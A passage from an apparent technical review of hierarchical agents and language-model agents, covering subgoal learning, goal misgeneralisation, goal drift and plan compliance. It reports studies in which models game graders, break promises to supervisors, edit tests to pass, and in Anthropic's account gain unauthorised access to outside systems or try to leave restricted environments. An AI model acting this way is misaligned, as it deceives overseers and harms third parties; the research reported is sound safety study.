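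Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue in *Strict Subgoal Execution* that relabelling causes managers to keep choosing subgoals that workers cannot reach. In their system, SSE, the manager picks a place on a map, and a standard algorithm finds the shortest route there through a network of waypoints. The worker follows the waypoints one at a time. The manager then learns from three kinds of record.

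If the worker reaches the subgoal, the manager gets a record with the full reward collected on the way, and the episode continues. If it doesn't, the manager gets a record with the original subgoal and a reward of zero, and the episode ends. The system also adds a second record, for partial success, if the worker reached at least one waypoint. For example, if the subgoal is 10 metres down a corridor and the worker gets stuck after the waypoint at 6 metres, the first record has the 10-metre subgoal, zero reward and the end of the episode. The second has the 6-metre waypoint as a subgoal the worker reached, with the reward it had collected by then.

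The record of the partial success is relabelled, and the record of the failure is kept alongside it. From both, the manager learns roughly how far the worker can get. A manager trained this way might become too cautious, so a separate exploration policy sends the worker to the final goal, the subgoal the manager rates highest or a rarely visited place, each a third of the time.

SSE also steers routes away from places where the worker tends to fail. It multiplies the length of each link in the network by max(1, c_d · ρ), where ρ is the share of failed episodes around the waypoint at the end of the link and c_d is usually 5. At that value, a failure rate of 40% doubles the link's length, and a rate below 20% leaves it unchanged. The worker can still go through a dangerous bottleneck if there is no other route.

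Hwang and colleagues compared SSE with seven other methods, including HIRO, in nine environments. In five, an ant had to find its way through a maze. In two others, it had to collect one or two keys before going to the goal, and in the last two, a robot arm had to reach one or two targets around obstacles. Both versions of SSE learned all nine tasks. The other methods largely failed on the tasks with keys or two targets, though some did reasonably well on easier mazes.

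Hwang and colleagues plot success rates as learning curves and give exact learning times for two tasks. In a maze with a bottleneck, SSE needed 432 episodes to reach 60% success, compared with 425 and 726 for two other methods, BEAG and NGTE. On the task with one key, SSE needed 1,658 episodes, and the other two never reached 60%. Strict recording was no faster than the best alternative on the simpler task, but it made a large difference when the agent had to do things in sequence. On the task with two keys, SSE failed to learn at all when Hwang and colleagues replaced its records with conventional relabelling.

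They do not report how often the worker reaches its subgoals, although the method is meant to improve this rate. Task success gives an indirect estimate. After about 3 million steps, the agent completed the two-key task with three subgoals, one for each key and one for the goal. An episode ends when the worker misses a subgoal, so the worker must reach all three to complete the task this way. If it reached each with probability 0.9, it would complete the task about 73% of the time.

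This estimate covers only the subgoals that the manager has learned to choose. A manager can raise the attainment rate by avoiding hard subgoals, even if the worker is no more capable. The rate also depends on how close the worker must get for a subgoal to count as reached. In the ant mazes, SSE requires the worker to come within 0.5 units of a subgoal, while the task requires it to come within only 5 units of the final goal. When Hwang and colleagues reduced the subgoal threshold to 0.1, the agent did worse on long tasks because the worker put too much effort into reaching subgoals precisely.

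### Choosing predictable subgoals

In *S3*, Srivastava and Jerath (2026) argue that relabelling treats only the symptoms of instability. They propose that the manager should prefer subgoals whose results it can predict. If the worker usually gets through a narrow doorway but always reaches a nearby junction, the junction is the better subgoal, other things being equal. Their system trains a network to predict how widely the worker's position may vary at the end of its allotted time, and penalises the manager in proportion to that spread. The penalty's effects are designed to cancel out over an episode, so in theory it speeds up learning without changing which policy is best.

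In a test with five random seeds and 5 million steps, Srivastava and Jerath's method succeeded in 37.4% of attempts at Ant Fall, compared with 5.9% for HIRO. In the other two tasks, it did about as well as a method that restricts the manager to nearby subgoals, scoring 18.6% to that method's 18.0% in Ant Push and 82.7% to its 83.2% in Ant Maze. Srivastava and Jerath expected this pattern because predictability matters most where a small error can't be undone, as when the block lands in the wrong place.

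The penalty measures how widely the worker's final positions scatter, not how far they are from the subgoal, so a worker that always stops a metre short would incur no penalty. The Termination Critic had a similar limitation. In Ant Push, at least, the worker's final positions gathered around the subgoal during training and moved away from the area where a push would permanently block the route.

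### Revaluing old subgoals

Liu and Jing keep the original subgoal in the record and recalculate what it is worth with the current worker. They can do so because the effect of a single action does not depend on who chose it. If the robot pushes off with its left legs in a certain position, it moves in the same way whatever subgoal the worker was pursuing. Their method therefore learns values one step at a time, and keeps track of how many steps remain until the manager chooses again. Leaving out the case where an episode ends early, the value of taking action a in state s with subgoal g and t steps left is

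Q_t(s, g, a) = E[r + V_{t−1}(s′, g′)] if t > 1

Q_1(s, g, a) = E[r + γV_H(s′, g_new)]

Here r is the reward from the task, s′ is the next state and g′ is the same target measured from the new position. In the last step before the manager's next decision, the value depends on the new subgoal, g_new, instead of g′, and g_new will last for H steps. V_t(s, g) is the value of Q_t for the action that the current worker would take. The manager can then estimate the value of setting the subgoal "4 metres east" for the current worker, even if the worker went north when the manager first set it. The estimate is reliable only if the log contains enough actions like those the current worker would choose.

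Liu and Jing combine this calculation with HIRO-style relabelling, which gets 95% of the weight in their main tests. After 10 million steps, the combination succeeded in 32.8% of attempts at Ant Fall, compared with 9.6% for HIRO. With five seeds, the 95% interval for the difference was 8.8 to 39.2 percentage points. In Ant Push, the combination succeeded in 14% of attempts and HIRO in 0%, but the interval for that difference included zero. On one task with a robot arm, turning relabelling off raised the new method's success rate from 32% to 96%. Relabelling can therefore reduce success, although in Ant Push and Ant Fall its effect depended on its weight.

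HIRO's own results on Ant Fall vary a great deal between these experiments:

| Experiment | Training steps | HIRO | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nachum and colleagues | 10 million | 66% | none |
| Srivastava and Jerath | 5 million | 5.9% | 37.4% |
| Liu and Jing | 10 million | 9.6% | 32.8% |

The difference is partly due to the measure, since Nachum and colleagues report the best policy found during training, while Liu and Jing report success at the end of training. But neither new method matched HIRO's original figure, so their advantage over HIRO within each experiment may not hold against the original version.

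### Robots that take commands in words

In many current robots, the manager's subgoals are sentences. The upper level is a vision-language model, a network that produces text from images and text. The lower level is a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a command into movements. In *Hi Robot* (2025), the upper level interprets the scene and the user's request and passes on short commands such as "grasp the cup". Physical Intelligence, the company that developed the system, describes a case in which a user tells a robot clearing a table, "that's not trash". The upper level identifies the object the user means and changes its next command.

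Physical Intelligence's newer system, π0.7, has the same division. According to the company, the upper level turns the task into instructions for subtasks, and a separate model can add images of what each subgoal should look like. People can also talk the robot through a new task step by step. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* explains that the company can use these sessions to train an upper level that gives the commands itself. It also reports that a two-armed robot folded T-shirts with an 80% success rate, although the company had no examples of that robot folding anything.

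The 80% figure counts finished tasks, so it does not show how often the lower level follows a command. If the only task available is folding a T-shirt, a robot may fold it whatever the command. *RoboFollow* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2026) argues that many impressive success rates have this weakness and introduces a test in which every training scene allows several different tasks. *Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) kept the scene the same and changed the instruction, sometimes to an unrelated sentence. The changes affected the robots' performance and the networks' intermediate predictions, but the words of the instruction contributed only weakly to the final choice of action.

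*GE-Act 2.0* (2026), which describes another lower-level robot model, measures instruction-following separately from task completion. Its "Follow Score" records whether the robot reaches for the object in the instruction and no other, while its success rate requires the robot to complete the whole action. A robot that reaches for the right cup but drops it passes only the first measure. Separate measures help to locate a fault, because a robot that misunderstood the command needs a different fix from one that is clumsy.

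Neither measure covers instructions about how to do something, such as carrying the cup upright. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) treats following such instructions as a separate ability and suggests that robots may lack it because standard training data pair a whole episode with one sentence describing the task. The robot may therefore learn to use language only to identify the task. An upper level that detects the cup tipping would then have no effective way to correct it.

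## Subordinates that pursue a different goal from the one they were given

A lower level can fail the level above it for at least four reasons, and each needs a different remedy. For example, a robot that spills the coffee may lack the skill to hold a cup level, or it may have learned to use its command only to identify the task and ignore the rest of it. More practice at holding cups would help only in the first case.

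A lower level can fail to serve a higher-level goal in several ways. One is inability, where it pursues its subgoal but can't reach it. With a misstated subgoal, it does what the instruction says, but the instruction leaves out something the higher goal requires. With a mislearned goal, it pursues a different goal that happened to coincide with the subgoal throughout training. In displacement, it keeps pursuing a subgoal that no longer serves its purpose.

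### How to tell the causes apart

The taxi driver who has to reach the station by nine could fail in any of these ways. The table gives a test for each.

| Cause | What the driver does | Test | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | gets lost in fog | make the same subgoal easier | the driver now reaches it |
| Misstated subgoal | takes a toll road, because nobody mentioned money | add the missing condition to the instruction | the driver now meets the condition |
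| Mislearned goal | goes to the end of the high street, where the station stood when the driver was learning | separate the subgoal from whatever accompanied it in training | the driver follows what accompanied it |
| Displacement | stops for petrol as instructed, then spends the morning comparing prices | keep the instructions but erase the record of work on the subgoal | the driver heads for the station |

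A language-model agent's memory of a task is usually just the text in its context, so it is easy to erase, unlike a human driver's memory of the morning. The tests work best when they change one thing at a time. A failure can also have several causes, and reminding a distracted driver of the wedding might help even if the original instruction was complete.

### The coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstrations of mislearned goals, which they call goal misgeneralisation. Their best-known example uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The agent receives a reward of 10 for the coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next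 to a wall.

Langosco and colleagues trained the agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 different levels, then moved the coin to random places. The agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The reward had been correct, but running to the right had earned exactly the same reward in training and was apparently easier to learn.

The agent's success rate can hide the fact that it is pursuing a different goal. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The difference may only mean that the standard agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

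Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the agent was heading for the wall or just moving right. When they made the wall permeable, the agent went through it all 114 times it got there. Yet the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest estimates just before the wall, so anyone using them to work out where the agent was going would have been wrong.

More varied training helped a great deal. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original result and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could handle coins placed anywhere. But in a maze game where the agent had to find cheese, the agent kept relying on location unless the cheese could appear across quite a large area during training.

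Designers also have to anticipate which features to vary in training. In another maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line. When they then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time. The designers might have meant the goal to be the line's shape, but nothing in training distinguished shape from colour.

A misstated reward can lead to similar behaviour, but Langosco and colleagues point out a difference. An agent that exploits a misstated reward scores well on it, while an agent with a mislearned goal scores badly on the very reward that trained it. To separate mislearned goals from inability, they compare two explanations of the agent's path, τ. One is that the agent is pursuing some goal, which gives the path a probability p_agt(τ), averaged over possible goals. The other is that it is only following fixed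 responses to what it observes, which gives a probability p_dev(τ). Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the reward is low and, on average,

p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ)

They checked this definition on artificial paths through a grid. They scored each explanation by the negative logarithm of the paths' probability under it, so a lower score means a better explanation. For paths that led efficiently to the goal's old location, the first explanation scored 14.1 and the second 30. For paths that imitated an agent lost off its memorised route, the first scored 72 and the second 69. The calculation soon becomes impractical in larger environments, so simple tests such as moving the coin are more useful in practice.

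Mislearned goals can resemble displacement. In the game Keys and Chests, an agent earned a reward only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, and twice as many keys as chests in the test. In the test, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Collecting keys was originally a means of opening chests, but the network had no memory of its earlier moves, so there was no record to erase. Training had built the preference for keys into its policy.

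### Workers that learn to pass the check

The coin was at the end of the level only because the game's designers put it there. But when an automated grader scores a model's work during training, the rewarded behaviour always comes with a high score. A model may therefore learn to pursue high scores from the grader instead of the goal the grader is supposed to measure.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call this reward-seeking, which they define as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. In an example from a shorter account of the study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a user asked for a random odd number, but the model answered 4 because a stray block of data showed a grader that rewarded even numbers.

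The grader usually rewards what the user wants, so a model that follows the grader usually behaves just like one that follows the user. A capable model may recognise a disagreement between grader and user as a test if the prompt states it, so Højmark and colleagues instead trained two copies of each model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents described a grader that preferred one style of code, f, and users who preferred the opposite style, ¬f. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The documents never described a model acting on these preferences, so the copies had no example to imitate.

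The measure of reward-seeking is

gap = R(G_f, U_¬f) − R(G_¬f, U_f)

Here R is how often a copy writes code in style f, G is the grader's preference, and U is the users' preference. If the first copy uses the style 70% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the users' preference would have a negative gap. The documents had to include both preferences because a model that learned only the grader's preference might infer that users shared it.

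Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run aimed at improving capabilities, with no safety training. They set four parties against each other in pairs: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. On average over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader, while the gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on short programming tasks but uncertain on some others.

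They then tested honesty by requiring an agent to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish its task. Some copies of the agent had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and others had learned the reverse. The table shows how often the copies broke the promise.

| Version of the model | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
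|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In one transcript the researchers selected, the late version recalled that the leadership regarded any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader would only run tests on the code, and broke its promise. The difference between early and late versions also appeared in a second test, where an agent was under pressure to falsify reports.

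The method gave sensible results on models whose tendencies were already known. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models in a way that led them to cheat on coding tasks by editing the tests. After that training, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 points in one model and from 2 to 15 points in the other.

The o3 results come from a single training run and mostly from short coding tasks. They do not describe the released model, which had safety training. Differences in how convincing the documents were could also affect the size of a gap, but they can't easily explain why the gap grew, since the early and late versions learned from the same documents.

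A worker in a hierarchy is in a similar position, with its manager's check as the grader. Under reward hiding, the worker is rewarded only for passing that check. Suppose a taxi company pays its driver whenever the cab's tracker comes within 50 metres of the station. The driver might learn to go to the station or to go wherever the tracker registers an arrival, and both earn the same pay. If a road bridge crosses the tracks within that distance, a driver who has learned to satisfy the tracker might leave the passenger on the bridge, and the company would still record the trip as a success.

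Further training with the same tracker would not correct this, because the driver already earns full pay. The company could find out what the driver has learned by setting up cases where the check and the instruction disagree, as Højmark and colleagues did. Their study did not include a manager and worker, so it does not estimate how often workers learn to satisfy the check instead of the instruction.

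### When a subgoal outlasts its purpose

*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents give up a temporary subgoal once it has served its purpose. Each agent managed a simulated investment fund whose overall goal was to minimise the emissions of the companies it owned. The agent was told to maximise profit first, until a set condition was met, such as the fund reaching a certain size. It then had to return to cutting emissions and sell its high-emission stocks. The profit phase lasted between 2 and 64 trading quarters, and Arike and colleagues measured the agent's behaviour over the next ten.

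They measured goal drift in two ways, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Drift through action is the difference between the share of the available budget that the agent put into low-emission stocks and the share for an agent that had pursued low emissions from the start. If these shares are 60% and 80%, the score is 0.2. Drift through inaction is how much more of the agent's final portfolio, compared with the other agent's, consists of high-emission stocks that it should have sold.

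All the agents drifted more after longer temporary phases, but by widely varying amounts. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted through action in 240 runs. But in the hardest version, where 64 quarters of profit-seeking were followed by emails and news articles that favoured profit, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.72 for drift through inaction. In general, the agents were worse at selling the old stocks than at choosing new ones.

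Arike and colleagues then erased the agent's context at the end of the temporary phase but kept its instructions and portfolio. Drift no longer increased with the length of that phase, so the portfolio's growing complexity was not the cause. Filling the context with a single repeated token also produced much less drift in most cases, which suggests that distance alone from the original instructions mattered little. The researchers think the agents were continuing the pattern of their own earlier actions, but consider the evidence only suggestive.

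Those models date from 2024. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) found that most newer models resisted similar pressure in a stock-trading simulation, but they often drifted when they took over a context in which a weaker agent had already drifted.

*Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Gong et al., 2026) describes displacement in agents that search for answers to questions. One agent had to identify an actress as a step towards its answer. It identified her in the first search, then made three more searches about the same film instead of moving on. In a team of agents, the verifier repeatedly rejected the answers the searchers delivered. Both agents did something that would have been reasonable at another point in the task.

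Shen and colleagues added a steering agent, which monitors the work and intervenes when it departs from the overall goal. The agent first quickly estimates how much an intervention would change the outcome, and reasons about what to do only if the estimate is high enough. To train it, they returned to intermediate points in earlier runs, tried several interventions, and compared the final results with those of runs that continued without intervention.

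The trained steering agent raised the average score on seven sets of questions from 42.7 to 49.4 out of 100, intervening about once per task. An untrained one raised it by only 1.8 points. In a team of five agents, trained steering at every handover raised the score by 5.3 points. Untrained steering lowered it by 7.1 points and more than doubled the number of turns, so a supervisor that judges progress badly can make a team perform worse than it would with no supervisor.

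The steering agent used a stronger model than the searcher, so some of the improvement may come from extra knowledge rather than from correcting drift. But the same model helped less when it only made a plan beforehand or checked the answer afterwards, even with training. The steering agent also learned from a score, so in principle it could learn to pursue the score instead of the goal, as a worker could.

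### Harm in pursuit of an assigned task

A lower level can also keep to its assigned task and still act against the task's purpose. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish whether an agent's objective is authorised from whether each of its actions serves that objective. Their example is an agent that deletes the company's production database to fix a storage overflow. The agent is still working on the authorised problem, but the request to free up space did not authorise deleting the database.

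In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four real incidents of this kind, in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security exercises. The models had to find a hidden piece of information and had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The exercises were meant to test the models' abilities safely, but the models did harm in trying to complete them. Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the assigned task or tried to conceal what they did.

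Some of these actions may have happened because the prompts did not specify which systems were part of the exercise, though inability does not explain any of them. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. When researchers reran parts of the incident with clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model was much less likely to continue.

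Claude Mythos 5 was less responsive. It repeatedly said it was in a simulation, and Anthropic at first accepted this as the explanation. Researchers then edited the record to make it clearer the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards continuing the task. This is close to displacement, though Anthropic could not identify a single cause in training.

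### Whether more capable subordinates are more faithful

It is natural to expect these problems to diminish as models improve. The argument runs as follows:

1. A lower level fails the higher goal because it cannot carry out its instruction or does not understand what the instruction is for.
2. A more capable lower level is better at both.
3. A lower level that understands the purpose of its instruction will act on it.
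4. A more capable lower level therefore serves the higher goal more reliably.

A more capable subordinate fails less often through inability and can more easily correct a misstated subgoal. For example, a driver who knows what train tickets cost can avoid the toll road without being told. But this helps only if the driver acts on the traveller's purpose, because a driver who has learned to satisfy the tracker can use the same knowledge of the city to find the bridge.

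The argument also leaves out mislearned goals and displacement. The CoinRun agent was good at getting through levels, and more skill would have taken it past the coin more reliably. Langosco and colleagues warn that an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal may do far more damage than an incompetent one. The argument also assumes that understanding leads to action, which is doubtful because the late version of o3 could recall what OpenAI's leadership wanted and do the opposite.

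There is evidence that better models are more faithful to the goals they are given. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best agent at returning to its original goal in the investment test, and the newer models in *Inherited Goal Drift* resisted pressure well. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, which are both newer. In a separate test, the rate of attempts to leave a restricted environment fell from 56% for the older Claude Opus 4.6 to 0% for Mythos 5.1.

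In other results from the same studies, by contrast, the larger or newer models did worse. When Arike and colleagues made profit the overall goal, stated it only briefly and applied pressure to cut emissions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o had drift scores above 0.9, while their smaller counterparts scored between 0.5 and 0.6. In Anthropic's simulated incident, Opus 4.6 took severely harmful actions in 21% of runs, less often than Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1. Anthropic cautions that an automated auditor was trying to provoke these actions, and that the newer models took them only when they stated, correctly, that the situation was simulated.

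Comparisons between different models can't isolate the effect of capability, because developers change the training in other ways too. Comparisons within a single model's training are more informative. In the o3 run, the model sided with the grader more as its capabilities training continued. Anthropic compared the final Mythos 5 with a version that branched off partway through training and practised on more tasks designed to teach appropriate limits. Some of these tasks are impossible to complete legitimately, and the model is rewarded only for accepting failure. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher means more biased reasoning, the version with more practice averaged about 2.8 and the final Mythos 5 about 4.1. Each comparison covers only one training run or pair of versions, but both suggest that a subordinate's faithfulness depends heavily on what its training rewards, and that even a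 more capable subordinate needs to be tested for it.

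## Whether language-model agents carry out the plans they state

Many language-model agents begin a task by writing a plan or reading one that a person has supplied. This plan is usually only text, so the agent can depart from it, whereas in an HTN planner the chosen decomposition determines which actions can follow.

### Why a written plan is only advice

Most of these agents work in a loop known as ReAct, for reasoning and acting. A surrounding program, the scaffold, gives the model a context that contains its instructions, the task and a record of the work so far. The model writes some reasoning and picks an action, such as opening a file. The program executes the action and adds the result to the context, and the model reads the longer context and picks again. If a_i is the agent's i-th action and o_i is what it observed afterwards, the policy π chooses the next action from

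π(a_t | instructions, task, plan, a_1, o_1, …, a_{t−1}, o_{t−1})

The plan is one of the model's many inputs. The program running the agent does not track which step the agent has reached, and it executes whatever action the model picks, even if the plan does not include it. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, therefore call such plans advisory, and suggest that a plan loses influence as error messages and file contents lengthen the context. Context length may not be the main cause, though, because Arike and colleagues' investment agents mostly drifted much less when the extra context was only filler.

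### Scoring a run against a given plan

Liu and colleagues studied SWE-agent, a scaffold for programming agents, on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs. SWE-agent's standard plan has four phases. The agent navigates the code to find the bug, reproduces it with a new failing test, patches the code, and validates the patch by running tests.

The study tested four models under eight settings: no plan, the standard plan, the standard plan repeated every five steps, and five variations on it. Two variations left out reproduction or validation, two added runs of the project's existing tests or a closing summary, and one put patching before reproduction. The first version of the study covers 16,991 runs, and a later version covers 21,120.

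Liu and colleagues score each run in three ways:

- Phase compliance (PPC) is the share of the planned phases that occur at all.
- Order compliance (POC) looks at when each planned phase first occurs. It is the size of the largest group of phases that began in the planned order, divided by the number of planned phases.
- Phase fidelity (PPF) is the number of planned phases divided by the number of planned phases plus any unplanned kinds of phase in the run.

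The overall score is their geometric mean:

PC = (PPC · POC · PPF)^{1/3}

Suppose an agent goes through all four phases and adds no others, but reproduces the bug before navigating the code. Three of the four phases are still in the planned order, so the score is (1 × 0.75 × 1)^{1/3}, or about 0.91. An agent that only navigates and patches scores (0.5 × 0.5 × 1)^{1/3}, or about 0.63. Skipping a phase lowers the score twice, because the phase counts as missing and also can't be in order.

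An agent can get a perfect score without achieving the purpose of any phase. For example, a test counts as reproduction even if it fails to reproduce the bug.

| Model | Compliance when it fixed the bug | Compliance when it didn't | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral-small | 0.92 | 0.90 | 64.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 38.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 39.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.75 | 0.77 | 56.3% |

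Devstral-small completed nearly every planned phase in order. It lost compliance points almost entirely for adding unplanned phases, mainly running the project's existing tests, which is good practice. DeepSeek-V3 rarely added phases but often skipped or reordered them. GPT-5 mini tended to skip the reproduction phase on easy bugs and followed the plan more closely on hard ones. On the hardest bugs, its compliance averaged 0.83 when it succeeded and 0.68 when it failed.

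The gap in compliance between successful and failed runs was statistically significant only for Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1. Even for these models, low compliance could be a result of failure as well as a cause, because an agent that never finds the bug may never reach validation.

Changing the plan gives better evidence. When Liu and colleagues removed the plan, all four models fixed fewer bugs. The DeepSeek models' performance dropped the most, although they had followed the plan less closely than Devstral-small. A plan can apparently help an agent that doesn't fully carry it out.

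Agents generally did worse with a poor plan than with no plan. When the plan left out reproducing the bug, GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small reproduced bugs less often than with no plan and fixed notably fewer of them. They did worse because they followed the plan. The figures for DeepSeek-R1 are harder to interpret because, under the same plan, it wrote its tool calls in the wrong format in 349 cases.

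Repeating the plan every five steps raised the success rate of all four models. Liu and colleagues report that the reminders brought agents back from side tasks, such as exploring unrelated directories. But overall compliance clearly rose only for DeepSeek-V3, so the reminders may have helped mainly by keeping the agents focused on the bug.

Agents also sometimes comply with a plan largely because they would have taken similar steps without it. With no plan in its context, Devstral-small still mostly navigated, reproduced, patched and validated in that order, presumably because of its training. Its compliance score of 0.92 could therefore easily lead someone to overestimate how much a different plan would change its behaviour.

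On SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of bugs that are less likely to be in the models' training data, compliance was 13% lower on average. The DeepSeek models spent most of their effort on searching and patching and often never reached validation. This comparison covers only the 31 bugs that at least one model could fix under the standard plan.

### Plans that agents write themselves

An agent might follow its own plan more closely than one written by a person. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) compared three conditions. In the first, the agent worked in the ordinary loop without a plan. In the second, it chose a type of plan, wrote one, and worked in the same loop with the plan in its context. In the third, it chose a type of plan and a program enforced the matching structure.

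There were four types of plan. A predefined plan is a fixed list of steps. A sequential plan lets the agent revise the remaining steps after each one. A hierarchical plan divides the task into subgoals and assigns them to workers. With a search plan, the agent tries several complete plans and keeps the best result.

For the second condition, Oota and colleagues checked whether the agent carried out every step of its plan in the stated order, allowing extra actions in between. The table shows the share of runs that passed.

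| Tasks | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks in text) | 27.4% | 23.7% | 21.5% |
| Mind2Web (using websites) | 44.6% | 36.1% | 28.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs) | 25.4% | 23.5% | 12.1% |
| WebArena (using websites) | 67.9% | 42.2% | 61.4% |

The share fell steeply as plans grew longer, as the results for Qwen3.6-35B show:

| Tasks | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps | More than 10 |
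|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 36.5% | 9.5% | 1.2% | 0% |
| Mind2Web | 31.5% | 17.9% | 8.6% | 4.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 22.3% | 13.6% | 5.9% | 3.6% |
| WebArena | 59.1% | 39.7% | 18.4% | 5.4% |

Part of this fall occurs because one missed step is enough to fail the check. If the agent carries out each step with probability 0.77, independently of the others, it completes about 31% of plans with four or five steps, 18% of those with six or seven, and 10% of those with nine. The Mind2Web results are close to these figures, and the SWE-bench results fit a similar calculation with a lower probability. The share fell faster on ALFWorld and WebArena, so the agent also became less reliable at each step there as plans got longer, which may be because longer plans go with harder tasks.

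The check is rough. Two people judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs and agreed on 71%. Their agreement was 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the program's agreement with each of them was 0.31 and 0.34. The reported percentages are therefore better for comparing how often agents keep to plans of different lengths than for stating exactly how often they do so.

The check is also too strict for sequential plans, which by definition the agent may revise. But that does not explain most of the failures, because the agents also broke predefined plans, in which they had declared that the steps would not change. On Mind2Web, DeepSeek-V4-Flash followed 57% of its sequential plans and only 29% of its predefined ones.

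### What enforcement adds

In the third condition, the plan determines what the program does. For a predefined plan, the program gives the agent one step at a time and never changes the list of steps. For a hierarchical plan, it sends each subgoal to a worker in turn. The agent still picks the actions within a step, but it cannot abandon the plan's structure partway through.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded in 48% of ALFWorld tasks with an unenforced plan and 92% with the best type of enforced plan. On SWE-bench Verified, the corresponding rates were 36% and 44%. The other columns make it harder to attribute these gains to following a plan.

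| Tasks | No plan | Plan as advice | Fixed plan, enforced | Type chosen by the agent, enforced | Best type, enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 44% | 48% | 56% | 72% | 92% (search) |
| Mind2Web | 5.8% | 3.8% | 4.8% | 5.1% | 5.7% (search) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 38% | 36% | 37% | 42% | 44% (hierarchical) |
| WebArena | 46% | 47% | 37% | 46% | 58% (search) |

The 92% comes from search, which ran about three plans per ALFWorld task, each from a fresh start, and had a judge pick the best result. Extra attempts explain only some of the gain. When Oota and colleagues gave the agent without a plan three attempts and the same judge, it succeeded in 53% of tasks. Even a judge that always recognised a successful attempt would have raised this only to 60%. Hierarchical plans reached 84% without such retries. But holding the agent to a fixed list of steps raised success only from 48% to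 56%, and on WebArena it lowered success by ten points. Most of the benefit therefore came from particular ways of organising the work, such as dividing it into subgoals or comparing several attempts.

The agent also did not need to finish its plan to succeed. With enforced hierarchical plans on ALFWorld, DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded in 84% of tasks but completed every step within its action limit in only 37%, so in nearly half of all tasks it reached the goal with some steps left undone. With fixed plans, it completed every step more often, in 59% of tasks, but succeeded less often.

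A person also has to know which type to enforce. The "best" column uses the type that turned out to work best on the same tasks. When the agents chose for themselves, they matched plan types to tasks no better than a random shuffle of their choices would have.

Enforcement has a clearer purpose when a person cares about the procedure as well as the result. In *One Step at a Time*, Schabert and Peters (2026) tested four models on written business procedures in 13 areas, such as triaging complaints and classifying dangerous goods. In one condition, the model had the whole procedure in its instructions. In the other, a server released one step at a time and waited for a report before releasing the next.

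In a task about vetting business customers, between 31% and 49% of each model's correct answers came from runs that bypassed the prescribed checks when the procedure was only advice. When the procedure was released one step at a time, the share fell to between 0% and 8%. A company that has to show it checked its customers would regard the runs that bypassed the checks as failures, even though the answers were right. A test of the final answer can't distinguish carrying out a task from reaching its end state, but HTN planners can express this difference, such as that between building a house and having one.

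Across all the procedures, step-by-step release raised adherence from 76–95%, depending on the model, to 95–99%. Schabert and Peters counted a run as adherent if the model used at least half of the expected tools. When they required every tool, step-by-step release slightly lowered adherence for two of the four models, from 87% to 84% and from 89% to 83%. It reliably stopped models from ignoring a procedure altogether but didn't ensure that they completed it.

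The effect on accuracy depended on the model. For the smallest model, the share of answers that were correct and came from a run that followed the procedure rose by 6.5 percentage points. For the three larger models, the overall share of correct answers fell by 2.5 to 4.7 points. A model that receives one step at a time cannot look ahead or compensate for a mistake in the procedure, and this hurts a capable model more than a weak one.

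### Infidelity or adaptation

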